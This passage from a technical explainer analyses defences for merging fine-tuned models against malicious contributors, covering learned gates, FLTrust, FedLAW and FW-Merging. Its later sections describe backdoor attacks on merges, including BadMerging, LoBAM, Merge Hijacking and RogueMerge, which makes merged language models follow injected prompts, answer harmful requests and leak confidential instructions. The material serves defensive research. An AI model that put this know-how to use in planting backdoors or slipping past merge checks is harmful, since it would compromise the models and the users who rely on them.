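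Learned coefficients without a gate have a similar weakness. An unrestricted coefficient would be exactly 0 only by coincidence, whereas a hard concrete gate is 0 over a range of settings. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained one coefficient for each of eight image models, and the results ranged from 0.14 for a model of car types to 0.40 for one of traffic signs. None of the models was malicious, so there was no reason to exclude any of them. But even with a coefficient of 0.14, a weight of one million would contribute about 140,000 to the merged model's weight.

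Infinity is an exception, because computers treat 0 × infinity as undefined. The merger must still reject files containing infinities, or leave a shut-out model out of the sum instead of multiplying it by 0.

### When training and the final merge disagree

A gate can be shut in most training draws and still end up slightly open. The gate in the table's −2 row is shut in 60% of training draws, yet its final value is 0.043. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) found the same mismatch in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* when they gave each weight of an image classifier its own gate. Many gates were at zero during training, but none of the weights was zero in the final network.

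In larger experiments, learned gates worked well on a translation model, a transformer, but failed on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Hundreds of attempts on ResNet-50 produced either a network with nothing removed or one that did little better than guessing. Those experiments trained the weights and millions of gates together. Merging frozen models with a handful of gates is a much easier problem, so the failures are more a reason to tune the gates carefully than evidence that they would fail in a merge.

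Irureta and colleagues deal with the mismatch by training in two stages. For the first 540 steps, the gates that decide what to keep are random. For the last 360, each gate is either 0 or 1 and a fixed number are open, so the network being trained is much closer to the final one. Someone merging models could do the same, or at least test the merge with the final gate values before using it.

### Why the attacker's formula no longer works

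The lemma of Blanchard and colleagues, by which one contributor can dictate a weighted sum, requires coefficients that are fixed and nonzero. A gated merge meets neither condition. To make the merge equal a target U, the last contributor must find parameters θₙ such that

zₙ × θₙ = U − the other models' total contribution

where zₙ is the contributor's gate. With a fixed coefficient, the contributor simply divides by it. Here zₙ depends on θₙ, on the other models and on the merger's examples, so changing θₙ to fit the equation also changes the gate. If the gate shuts, the left side is 0 for every finite θₙ, and submitting larger numbers achieves nothing.

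This means the proof that an attacker can always succeed no longer applies, but some attacks may still work. If U does well on the merger's examples, training is unlikely to close the gate, and the contributor may still get U or something near it. The gate mainly protects against targets that do badly on those examples.

### What pushes a gate shut

The slope of the error with respect to a gate shows how strongly the examples push it. Write the merged model as

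w = z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + … + zₙθₙ

Raising zᵢ slightly moves w in the direction of θᵢ. By the chain rule, the error therefore changes at the rate

slope for gate i = (gradient of the error at w) · θᵢ

If the slope of the error with respect to a gate is positive, opening the gate further would increase the error, so training closes it. The slope is a product that includes θᵢ, so large parameters can make it large. If the gates multiply task vectors instead of whole models, τᵢ replaces θᵢ.

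In a simple example, a merge combines two models that have one weight each. The honest model's weight is 0.02, which is also the best value, and the malicious model's is 1000. The error is half the squared distance between the merged weight and 0.02. If both gates are at 0.5, the merged weight is 500.01 and the gradient of the error with respect to it is 499.99. The gradient with respect to the gate is about 500,000 for the malicious model and 10 for the honest one. Both are positive, so training pushes both gates towards closing, but it pushes the malicious model's gate 50,000 times as hard.

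The push on the honest gate is a mistake caused by the malicious model. With the malicious gate shut, the merged weight would be 0.01, and the slope for the honest gate would be −0.0002, which would open it further. How much harm the mistake does depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into steps. The table gives the first change in log α if both gates start at log α = 0, u is 0.5 for both, the learning rate is 0.05 and λ is 0:

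| Optimiser | Malicious gate | Honest gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | −11,250 | −0.225 |
| Gradient descent, all slopes together scaled to length 1 | −0.05 | −0.000001 |
| Adam | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Plain gradient descent permanently shuts the malicious gate in one step. Scaling the gradients means that shutting it takes about 50 steps, but the honest gate hardly moves. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each gradient by its own recent size. This cancels the malicious gate's much larger gradient, so both gates start closing at the same speed. In a real network, the honest gates could move towards open or closed, depending on the signs of their parameters.

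Irureta and colleagues used a version of Adam and limited the length of the gradient. This worked, but they were choosing among components of a single honestly trained model. For a merge that may include extreme values, plain gradient descent with a length limit looks safer, although the example is too simple to settle the choice.

The penalty also pushes gates shut, and it may matter more when no model is openly harmful. Irureta and colleagues compressed mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few for each word. As in soft merging, they froze the weights and learned gates. When they left out the term that pushed the number of open gates towards a target, virtually every gate stayed open until the second stage of training forced some to close. Including the term raised average accuracy on eight tests from 45.3% to 46.8% when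 they removed half the experts, but lowered it from 59.0% to 57.1% when they removed a quarter.

### Overflow when the gate starts open

A gate can learn only if the computer can calculate the error. Half precision, a 16-bit number format, cannot hold values above 65,504. If two successive layers each multiply their input by 1000, an input of 1 becomes a million and overflows to infinity. Thirteen such layers would also overflow standard 32-bit numbers, which go up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The error and its slopes may then be infinite or undefined, and if the optimiser updates the gates with an undefined slope, they become undefined too.

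Much training software avoids this by skipping any step with an undefined slope. But in a gated merge, the remaining steps are mostly those in which the malicious model's gate happened to be shut. In those steps, only the penalty pushes the gate to close, because the examples create no pressure to do so.

Starting the gates nearly shut gives limited protection. At log α = −3, a gate is open in 20% of draws, so it has an 89% chance of opening at least once in ten steps. At −10, it opens about once in 4,500 draws, but an honest model that starts there contributes just as rarely and has little chance to prove useful.

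Large values can disrupt training even without overflow. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, studied attention layers in bfloat16, a number format with a wide range but few significant digits. If the query and key weights grow too large, several near-maximal attention scores round to the same value, and rounding errors build up in one direction. In one experiment, training crashed around the time one part of an attention layer reached an extreme size, while a run that capped the growth continued. Li trained the weights themselves rather than a gate, but the same rounding could distort the gradients that reach a gate.

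Norm clipping before training avoids most of these problems. The gates then only have to decide which models are useful.

### When normalisation hides the size

In networks with normalisation layers, an extreme model can produce almost no slope. A normalisation layer rescales the outputs of the layer before it to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights of that earlier layer by 1000 leaves the network's final output unchanged. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) points out that this holds for layer normalisation, the kind common in transformers, only if the whole weight matrix grows by the same factor.

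Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, give two consequences for weights w whose overall size has no effect on the error:

gradient · w = 0

length of the gradient = G/‖w‖

Here G is the length the gradient would have if w were rescaled to length 1. The first equation holds because moving w along its own direction changes only its length. The second means that larger weights have smaller gradients.

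Applied to one layer of a gated merge, these facts limit the slope for the malicious gate. Let b be the malicious model's weights in that layer, z its gate and h the total contribution of the honest models, so that w = zb + h. The first equation then gives

gradient · b = −(gradient · h)/z

The left side is the slope for the malicious gate. Since the gradient has length G/‖w‖,

size of the slope ≤ G × ‖h‖/(z × ‖w‖)

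Suppose h has length 1, b has length 1,000,000 and the gate is at 0.5. Then ‖w‖ is about 500,000, and the slope is at most 0.000004 × G. The malicious model determines what the layer does, but the examples produce only a tiny gradient on its gate.

Halving the gate from 0.5 to 0.25 barely changes the error, because the malicious weights still outweigh the honest ones by 250,000 to 1 and normalisation cancels the change in size. The error starts to fall only when the gate is around one millionth, and with log α = 0, only about one draw in a million lands between 0 and that value. In many other draws the gate is exactly 0 and the network works well, but clipping makes the gradient zero there. The optimiser therefore gets almost no gradient that would push the gate towards 0.

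The penalty can still close the malicious model's gate because it applies at every step, regardless of the examples. In draws where that gate is shut, the honest models' slopes are normal again and can keep their own gates open. Setting λ to 0 removes this protection.

How far this applies to transformers is uncertain. Arora and colleagues analyse networks in which every layer has batch normalisation, and they note that the normalisation layers' own multipliers do not have this property, so an extreme value in one of them would still affect the error. Li also lists biases, residual connections (which carry a layer's input past it) and an unnormalised last layer as exceptions. But when Li measured the angle between weights and gradients in 24 matrices of a small language model, the average cosine was within a few thousandths of 0, close to the value the first equation gives. This was a single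 check on an ordinary model, so the flat slope in a gated merge remains a prediction.

### A shut gate rarely reopens

Louizos and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of clipping. When a draw gives exactly 0 or 1, a tiny change in log α leaves the gate's value unchanged, so the loss on the examples has zero slope. At log α = −3 this happens in about 81% of draws. As log α falls further, nearly every draw is 0, and only the penalty still moves the gate, always towards closing.

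This is useful when the model is malicious, because it stays out of the merge. But an honest model also stays out if training shuts its gate by mistake, which can happen in early steps when an extreme model is distorting every slope. The merger can check for such mistakes after training by reopening each shut gate in turn and measuring the error again.

With only a few models, the merger can test every combination of on/off gates directly instead of using slopes to learn them. Five models with one gate each allow 31 merges that include at least one model, and ten models allow 1,023. Testing them all avoids flat slopes and the problem of reopening gates, and a merge that overflows counts as a failed test. However, on/off gates cannot give a model partial weight.

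### One gate per model or one per layer

Jang and colleagues distinguish merging with one coefficient per model, one per layer of each model, and one per parameter. The slope for a shared gate is the sum of the slopes for all the parameters it controls. A gate for a whole model can therefore stay open despite a harmful layer if that layer's effect is small enough for helpful layers to outweigh it. A layer with extreme values will often dominate the sum, and the gate then shuts out the whole model, including its useful skill. Separate gates for each layer can shut out only the harmful layer.

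Finer control over the merging coefficients helps when none of the models is malicious. When Yang and colleagues merged eight image models, average accuracy was 69.1% with task arithmetic, 71.1% with one learned coefficient per model, and 80.1% with one per layer. The learned coefficients were generally smaller in early layers than in later ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that early layers detect general features, for which the base model is already adequate.

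Extreme values make it harder to train a separate gate for each layer. If all twelve layers of a malicious model contain them and every gate is at log α = −3, a single gate for the whole model would be shut in 80% of draws, but twelve independent gates would all be shut in only 7%. For most of the training, the honest models are therefore in a network that the malicious model is still disrupting. Testing every combination of gate settings is also infeasible, because five twelve-layer models have 60 gates in total and about 10¹⁸ possible combinations.

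When parameters share a gate, the penalty used by Louizos and colleagues multiplies the probability that the gate is open by the number of parameters behind it. This pushes the gates of larger layers harder toward closing, even if those layers are equally useful. Someone merging models can avoid this by choosing a separate penalty weight λ for each layer.

Separate gates can also all shut in the same layer. That layer then returns to the base model's weights if the gates multiply task vectors, or has all its weights set to 0 if they multiply whole models. Irureta and colleagues prevent a similar failure by requiring every layer to keep a minimum number of experts.

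Shutting out only some of a model's layers is a security risk. The remaining layers are probably harmless and worth keeping if the extreme values are accidental, but if someone inserted the values deliberately, the remaining layers also come from an attacker. Their gates stayed open only because the layers did no visible harm on the merger's examples. A merger who finds one layer shut out because of extreme values should therefore exclude the whole model unless there is an innocent explanation.

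## What a gate needs in order to recognise a bad model

Training closes a gate when a model raises the error on the merger's examples. The case for gating therefore depends on those examples. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. The merger has trusted examples.
2. The examples cover every skill worth keeping.
3. A bad model does visible harm on the examples.
4. There are few enough gates that training cannot simply fit the quirks of the particular examples.

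If all this holds and training finds the best settings, the gates on bad models close and those on useful models stay open. But training may close the gate on a good model if the examples leave out its skill, or leave the gate open on a bad model if its harm does not show on the examples.

### A few trusted examples against a malicious majority

No rule that uses only the parameters can withstand an attack when half or more of the contributors are malicious. Suppose five contributors submit values near 0.02 and five submit values near 1000. The rule receives the same ten numbers whichever group is honest, so it gives the same answer in both cases and is badly wrong in at least one.

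Trusted data can settle which group is honest. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, used them this way in federated learning. The server collects a small clean dataset, by default 100 examples, and trains on it in each round to produce its own update, g₀. It then combines the contributors' updates g₁ to gₙ as follows:

trust score of gᵢ = cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or 0 if the cosine is negative

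rescaled gᵢ = gᵢ × ‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖

combined update = average of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0), an honest contributor sends (0.8, 0.6), and two malicious ones send (−1000, 0) and (280, 960). A plain average of the three contributions would be about (−240, 320). The trust scores are 0.8, 0 and 0.28, and the combined update is about (0.67, 0.69). The second attacker turns the combined update 9 degrees away from the honest one, but the huge size of the malicious updates has no effect.

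The combined update cannot be longer than g₀, because every rescaled update has that length. It also lies within 90 degrees of g₀, because only updates within 90 degrees count. Both limits hold even if every contributor is malicious. Because the server sets the length, no contributor can shrink the others' updates by submitting a near-copy of the base model.

An update that points almost 90 degrees away from the right direction is still nearly useless. Cao and colleagues prove that repeated rounds end up near the best model however many contributors are malicious, but they assume a bowl-shaped loss and clean examples from the same distribution as the contributors' data. Their digit classifier trained for 2,000 rounds, whereas a merge usually has only one round.

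On handwritten digits, FLTrust with up to 90% malicious contributors was about as accurate as plain averaging with no malicious contributors. For attacks designed specifically against FLTrust, the paper's summary for six datasets gives lower limits, from about 40% to just over 60% malicious contributors. Rescaling was essential. When a fifth of the contributors enlarged their updates a hundredfold, the error rate was 94% without rescaling and 5% with it.

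A model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. The dataset was more useful for weighting clients' updates than for training a model from scratch.

Collecting 100 clean examples is often easy. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create such a dataset. They acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the dataset is poisoned, for instance because it came from the internet or an insider tampered with it. Someone merging models would face the same problem if they asked each contributor for examples of their model's skill, since a malicious contributor could send examples on which the bad model does well.

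### When the examples leave out a skill

Suppose someone merging models has examples of mathematics and code, and three honest contributors submit specialists in mathematics, code and Japanese. The specialists' task vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the error on the examples is half the squared distance between the merged task vector and the sum of the mathematics and code vectors. If the gate on the Japanese model has value z, that model adds z²/2 to the error. The slope of the error with respect to z is z, which is positive whenever the gate is open, so training closes the gate.

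The penalty on open gates would probably exclude the Japanese model even if that model had no effect on the examples. Removing the penalty would help this specialist, but in a network with normalisation layers it could also allow a model with extreme parameter values to be included.

If a specialist and an attacker are both shut out, each has a gate of exactly 0, so the merger cannot tell from the gates which one was malicious. The merger can compare their task vectors instead. If a shut-out model's task vector has an ordinary norm and no huge entries, the examples used to train the gates may not cover its skill. The merger can then collect some that do, such as Japanese examples for a Japanese specialist, and train the gates again. More examples would not help under rules like Krum, where a specialist loses influence because its parameters differ from the other models'.

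FLTrust's trust score, which is based on cosine similarity, would have the same problem in a merge. If the merger's own task vector is an equal mix of k perpendicular skills, its cosine is 1/√k with a specialist in any of those skills (0.5 for four skills) and 0 with a specialist in anything else.

Cao and colleagues tested poor coverage directly by drawing more and more of the 100 clean examples from a single digit. A fifth of the contributors were malicious in the two attacks, and the table gives error rates:

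| Share of clean examples from one digit | No attack (%) | Attack designed for Krum (%) | Attack designed for FLTrust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 40% | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 60% | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| 80% | 11 | 86 | 90 |
| 100% | 80 | 89 | 90 |

Moderate imbalance did little harm. When the clean data contained only one digit, the classifier failed even without an attack. The 80% row is more worrying for model merging because the system worked tolerably until it was attacked, so a trial run with honest models would not have revealed the weakness.

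A gate can also miss damage to skills that its examples don't test. If none of the examples is in Japanese, a malicious model can ruin the merged model's Japanese without raising the measured error.

### Irrelevant models and hostile ones

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *FW-Merging*, use examples to pick models from a large pool whose members' abilities are partly unknown. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the error at the current merged model and gives every candidate a score:

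score = gradient · candidate's parameters

The candidate with the lowest score should reduce the error fastest, judging by the slope alone. One version of the method moves the merged model towards that candidate. Another, used in the test below, takes several low-scoring candidates and learns a coefficient for each.

The researchers started with four image models and added sixteen more, each trained on a different task. They measured average accuracy twice, once on the four original tasks and once on all twenty:

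| Method | 4 tasks, 4 models (%) | 4 tasks, 20 models (%) | 20 tasks, 4 models (%) | 20 tasks, 20 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FW-Merging | 74.1 | 74.2 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| AdaMerging | 75.2 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 58.9 |
| TIES | 65.7 | 46.4 | 60.2 | 55.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 70.3 | 21.2 | 59.2 | 36.3 |

The sixteen extra models were irrelevant to the four original tasks, and adding them hurt performance on those tasks for all of these methods except FW-Merging. AdaMerging lost 14 points even though it learns its coefficients from data, so learned coefficients do not reliably exclude irrelevant models.

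The extra models were all non-malicious specialists in subjects such as flowers and handwritten characters. Ignoring them was the right choice when the examples covered only four tasks, but adding them raised FW-Merging's accuracy by 9 points when the examples covered all twenty. The specialists were equally good in both tests, which differed only in the tasks the examples covered.

An irrelevant model is a much weaker test than a hostile one because nobody designed it to get past the selection. FW-Merging's score grows in magnitude with the size of the parameters, and a hostile contributor can exploit this. Suppose the gradient is (0.1, −0.2). An honest candidate at (1.0, 1.1) scores −0.12, while a malicious one at (−1000, 1000) scores −300 and ranks first, because lower scores rank higher. A contributor who knows nothing about the gradient can submit huge random values and still have roughly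 a 50% chance of a very negative score.

A malicious model that ranks first won't necessarily get a large share of the merge, because the algorithm then chooses the step size or coefficients by measuring the error. But in the version that picks one candidate per step, only a tiny step towards the malicious model is safe. The algorithm may well pick the same model again at the next step, so the merge could make almost no progress.

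The paper's convergence guarantee gives no protection here either. It contains the term

L × D²/2

where D is the largest distance between any two candidates and L limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. Raising D from 1 to 1000 makes this term a million times larger. Norm clipping before selection would limit both the scores and D. Chen and colleagues did not test a hostile model.

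### Learning the weights without trusted data

Hospitals that cannot share records may be unable to give the merger any examples. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a method for this situation called FedLAW. Contributors measure the model's loss on their own data and report it, and the server learns how much weight to give each of them. It looks for the model and weights that minimise

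w₁ × loss reported by contributor 1 + … + wₙ × loss reported by contributor n

under three constraints. The weights must add up to 1, each must lie between 0 and a cap t, and at most s of them may be nonzero. Without the cap, the server could put all the weight on whoever reported the lowest loss. With five contributors, s = 4 and t = 0.25, the only possibility is to exclude one contributor and give each of the others 0.25. Raising t to 0.3 also allows weights such as 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

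FedLAW alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. Each round works like this:

1. The server sends out the current model, and every contributor returns a gradient gᵢ.
2. Using the current weights, the server combines the gradients into a trial model and sends that out too.
3. Contributors return their loss fᵢ on the trial model and a new gradient hᵢ.
4. The server computes a score for each contributor, wᵢ + αβ × gᵢ · (w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ) − βfᵢ, where α and β are step sizes.
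5. It keeps the s highest scores, sets the other weights to 0 and chooses the permitted weights closest to the scores it kept.
6. It returns to the original model and updates it with the new weights.

The score favours contributors who report a low loss and whose gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new gradients. Checking agreement matters because an attacker can reverse a gradient and still report a normal loss. A simpler version that used only the losses took longer to exclude such attackers.

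The trial model requires a second exchange of messages in every round in which the server updates the weights. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds, so the server can stop updating them after that. Someone merging finished models would need contributors to stay available for many of these exchanges.

#### The test with 40% malicious contributors

The main experiments had 200 contributors with very different data, because 90% of the images of each digit went to one group of contributors. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits when 40% of contributors were malicious. In one attack they reversed their gradients, and in the other, called "A Little Is Enough", they sent the honest average plus a small deviation within the normal spread:

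| Rule | Reversed gradients (%) | A Little Is Enough (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedLAW | 87.4 | 70.1 |
| Bulyan (Krum-style selection, then a median step) | 83.8 | 21.2 |
| Krum | 61.9 | 11.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 52.4 | 56.7 |
| Median | 52.1 | 56.0 |
| Geometric median | 10.0 | 55.5 |
| Centred clipping | 10.0 | 81.6 |
| Plain average | 10.0 | 84.2 |

FedLAW did best against reversed gradients, but even there it kept about 10% of the malicious contributors, and about 10% of those it excluded were honest. The researchers set s to 120, the true number of honest contributors, and gave Krum and the trimmed mean the true share of attackers. The paper suggests that a server without this knowledge could start with s = n and lower it gradually.

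Against the subtler attack, FedLAW did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. On colour photographs with 40% malicious contributors, FedLAW's accuracy was 28.3%, down from 66.5% with 10%, while plain averaging's was 33.0%. Small deviations from many contributors can evidently do serious harm without making any of them look bad, although the paper argues that attackers who stay close to the honest direction are too weak to do much damage.

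#### Why FedLAW still needs clipping

FedLAW's guarantee assumes that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one, which a server can enforce by clipping. An example with one parameter shows why this limit matters. Five contributors each have a weight of 0.2 and report equal losses. In both exchanges, the four honest ones send a gradient of 1 and the malicious one sends −1000. The weighted average of the new gradients is −199.2. Multiplying it by each contributor's first gradient gives −199.2 for the honest ones and +199,200 for the malicious one, so the malicious one gets the highest score.

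If the server first clips every gradient to length 1, the malicious gradient becomes −1 and the average is 0.6. Multiplying each gradient by the average then gives 0.6 for the honest contributors and −0.6 for the malicious one, which the server can exclude. Learned weights of this kind still need a size limit.

#### Losses that contributors report themselves

A contributor can also lie about the loss. The researchers tested attackers who sent nearly reversed gradients and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. The attackers' weights still fell almost to zero, but this took about 28 rounds instead of 22. They argue that the server could filter out bigger lies as outliers. Such filtering would be harder in a merge of specialists, because honest losses on translation and mathematics may differ widely.

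Comparing losses also disadvantages honest contributors with difficult data, whose losses are naturally higher. FedLAW's guarantee requires 2f + 2 ≤ n, where f of the n contributors are malicious, so it does not cover a malicious majority.

### Confidence as a substitute for labels

AdaMerging needs examples but no correct answers. Yang and colleagues train its coefficients to make the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test images as confident as possible. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives the possible classes the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

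entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 when one class gets all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. To justify the objective, Yang and colleagues compared entropy with the usual labelled loss on eight tasks and found that images with lower entropy also tended to have lower loss. But they measured this on models from honest contributors, and a malicious contributor can submit a model with low entropy and high loss.

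In this example, the first of three classes is correct, and the labelled loss is −log of the probability given to it:

| Prediction | Probabilities (%) | Entropy | Labelled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 98, 1, 1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Unsure but right | 40, 30, 30 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Confident and wrong | 1, 98, 1 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

An entropy objective scores a confident wrong answer as well as a confident right one, and better than an unsure right one. A model that confidently assigned every image to one class would therefore satisfy the objective almost perfectly. Training could then raise that model's coefficient and lower those of benign models that were sometimes unsure.

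Large parameters can produce this false confidence directly. Suppose a classifier's last layer gives three classes the scores 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities with an entropy of 0.83. Multiplying that layer's weights by 10 keeps the ranking of the classes but lowers the entropy to 0.0005. Some classifiers avoid this effect by rescaling their outputs, but they can still be confidently wrong.

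A small number of labels may help when no model is malicious. On the same four tasks and twenty models, FW-Merging scored 74.2% with the entropy objective and 80.1% with 100 labelled examples per task, though the two experiments may also have differed in other settings.

### How many gates a few examples can support

A merger who tries many gate settings may find one that does well on the available examples by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far this can go. Suppose the merger compares K possible merges on N independent examples. With at least 95% probability, every merge's measured accuracy is within

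√(log(40K)/(2N))

of its true accuracy. For five twelve-layer models, K is 31 with one on/off gate per model and about 10¹⁸ with one per layer, or 60 gates in total:

| Gates | Margin with 100 examples (points) | Margin with 1,000 examples (points) | Examples needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 6 | about 1,400 |
| 60 | 48 | 15 | about 9,100 |

These are worst-case limits, and actual errors are usually smaller. They do not strictly cover gates that can take any value between 0 and 1, but they indicate roughly how much data finer control requires.

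A model with extreme parameter values is easy to recognise. If it cuts accuracy from 80% to 10%, 100 examples are enough to expose it among 31 possible merges, but too few to tell whether a benign model that seems to add 3 points really helps. The margins also apply to average accuracy over all the examples, so anyone who wants the same certainty about each skill needs that many examples per skill.

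## Backdoored models with ordinary parameter values

Size checks and resistant averages catch values far from the others, and learned gates catch models that raise the error on the merger's examples. A backdoored model may evade all of these defences. It behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a rare word in a text. The parameter values that produce this behaviour can be as small as those from honest fine-tuning.

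### Why a gate stays open

*Backdoor Vectors* describes a backdoored model in a way that makes the problem easy to see. Take the parameters of a backdoored model and subtract those of an honest model fine-tuned for the same task. The difference is the backdoor vector b. If c is the honest model's task vector, then

backdoored task vector = c + b

When a gate multiplies this task vector, the slope of the error with respect to the gate is

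slope = (gradient · c) + (gradient · b)

If the skill in c is useful, the first term is negative and training opens the gate. The second term is close to zero, because moving the parameters along b hardly changes the error on inputs without the trigger. *Backdoor Vectors* confirmed this on CLIP, where adding more of b to a clean model kept its accuracy level but sharply raised the attack success rate. Training therefore adjusts the gate on a backdoored model in nearly the same way as it would without the backdoor.

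Measuring the norm may not help either. If c has length 1 and b is perpendicular to it with length 0.5, the task vector c + b has length √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. The norms of honest models' task vectors differ by more than this increase of 0.12. A coordinate-wise median would remove much of a backdoor that lies in changes only one model made, but it would also remove the specialists' skills that lie in such changes.

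Of the methods that researchers have tested against backdoors, AdaMerging, which learns its coefficients from unlabelled images, is the most similar to gating. In Zhang and colleagues' *BadMerging* experiments, an AdaMerging merge of clean models had an average accuracy of 82.72%, compared with 82.75% when a backdoored model replaced one of them. No realistic set of trusted examples could reveal a difference that small, and the merge containing the backdoored model was the more accurate of the two.

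Trusted data would expose the backdoor if it included correctly labeled examples with the trigger. But whoever merges the models does not know the trigger, and ordinary examples are very unlikely to contain it by chance.

### Dilution

In 2024, merging itself seemed to offer some protection. Naive averaging multiplies each task vector by a coefficient well below 1, which shrinks both b and c. This weakening is called dilution.

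Zhang and colleagues measured it by merging six fine-tuned copies of a small CLIP model, one of them from the attacker. The attacker's model recognised 100 kinds of animals and objects. The other five dealt with cars, scenes, satellite photographs, traffic signs and pets. The trigger was a patch covering 1% of the image, and the attack success rate was the share of patched test images that the merged model put in the attacker's chosen class:

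| Attack | Before merging (%) | Task arithmetic (%) | TIES (%) | AdaMerging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (older) | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Dynamic Backdoor (older) | 100 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 28.3 |
| BadMerging | 100 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

Zhang and colleagues tried four older attacks, and none had a success rate above 30% after merging. Most were below 10%. To find out why, they lowered the attacker's coefficient step by step and examined the model's internal representations of patched images. At a coefficient of 1, these representations formed a tight cluster, which the model assigned to the attacker's class. As the coefficient fell towards 0, each image's representation moved back to its true class. At the usual coefficient of 0.3, the model no longer assigned most images with the older triggers to the attacker's class.

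Zhang and colleagues introduced an attack that works at almost any merging coefficient. It succeeded in at least 96.7% of cases under all five merging methods they tried. Against a class from another contributor's task, it succeeded in 89% to nearly 100% of cases. Merging eight models instead of six lowered the rates only to about 93%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within 0.2 points of the accuracy of a merge with no backdoored model.

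Part of this strength comes from weaknesses already in the base model. Zhang and colleagues tested the patch on a task arithmetic merge that contained nothing from the attacker, and it still worked 96% of the time on the attacker's own task and 61% of the time on another contributor's. On the attacker's task, its success rate fell to 18% when the merge included a model for that task without a planted backdoor. Filtering out the malicious model would therefore not be a complete defense, and whoever merges the models would also need a clean model for the attacker's task.

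Later work casts doubt on how far dilution protects against older backdoors. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, published the following year, used TrojViT, a 2023 attack not designed for merging. Two of the six models had backdoors, and plain averaging gave each model a weight of one sixth. On the two attacked tasks, the triggers still worked 93% of the time. Models without backdoors scored 33% on the same measure, because they also put some images with a trigger in the attacker's class, but the backdoors' effect beyond that baseline clearly survived averaging.

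The harm also spread to tasks whose own models were clean. A clean model for reading house numbers put 36% of triggered images in the attacker's class, and this share rose to 73% when the models were merged by plain averaging. The researchers suggest that tasks share some parameters, so a backdoor in those parameters affects them all.

*LoBAM* showed that an attacker can succeed with less computing power. The attacker contributes one model and trains only an adapter instead of the whole network. When attackers could train only an adapter for a large CLIP model, BadMerging's success rate fell to between 32% and 66% under fixed merging rules, while LoBAM's was between 95% and 100%. LoBAM's rate was lower under AdaMerging, between 71% and 90%, so learned coefficients gave some protection on this model. But on two smaller CLIP models, LoBAM succeeded in at least 97% of cases under AdaMerging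 too.

### Language models

Yuan and colleagues found that two attacks designed for image classifiers, BadNets and BadMerging, had no effect on the language model Llama 3 8B after merging. They tested their own attack, Merge Hijacking, by merging three models trained to recognise paraphrases, match questions with answers and detect hate speech, respectively. The attacker supplied the paraphrase model. With task arithmetic, a rare word in the input made the merged model give the attacker's fixed answer every time on all three tasks. Across four merging methods, the attack's lowest success rate was 91.8%.

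The attack's success rate stayed at 100% when the number of merged tasks varied from two to six. It also remained high when the malicious model had a weight of 0.2 instead of a third. In the task arithmetic merge, the score for recognising paraphrases was 74.4%, compared with 77.8% for a merge without a malicious model. The other two scores differed by less than a point.

All of these tasks have short answers. *RogueMerge* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested longer generated text, merging models specialized in following instructions, mathematics, foreign languages and medicine. When Zhang and colleagues reran Merge Hijacking in this setting, its backdoor never worked. This does not show that Merge Hijacking is harmless in general, because the two groups used different tasks and target outputs, and researchers who introduce a new attack may tune older ones less carefully.

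RogueMerge's own backdoor worked in 99% to 100% of cases under four merging methods. Its attacker could also make the merged model obey instructions hidden in its input (known as prompt injection), answer harmful requests or reveal confidential instructions. The table gives the average rates over the same four merging methods, on prompts similar to those the attacker had used and on different ones:

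| Weakness | Honest merge, similar / different prompts (%) | With the attacker's model, similar / different prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0 / 0 | 100 / 99 |
| Prompt injection | 30 / 35 | 48 / 47 |
| Harmful requests | 2 / 27 | 77 / 68 |
| Confidential instructions | 8 / 8 | 78 / 79 |

The effect on prompt injection is much smaller than the others because honest merges already followed many injected instructions. Zhang and colleagues add that a model can successfully follow an injected instruction only if it can carry out the task.

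RogueMerge's success rate for harmful requests fell from 88% to 63.8% as the number of merged models grew to five. The backdoor still worked 84% of the time when the honest contributors had started from a different base model, a version of Llama 3 with further training on astronomy.

### How ordinary the parameters are

*LoBAM* gives the most direct measurements of how far fine-tuned models are from the base model. When the large CLIP model was fully fine-tuned, honest contributors' models were about 62 away, while BadMerging models were 129 and 172 away, two to three times as far. A strict norm check could reject the BadMerging models, but it would also reject honest models like those that Yoshida and colleagues trained at a high learning rate.

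LoBAM's malicious model was 57 from the base model, closer than the honest contributors' models, at settings where the attack's success had already levelled off. However, this comparison favours the attacker, because the honest contributors had trained whole networks while the attacker had trained an adapter. Backdoored models trained as adapters without LoBAM were only 4 to 9 from the base. A LoBAM model might therefore stand out in a merge where everyone contributes adapters.

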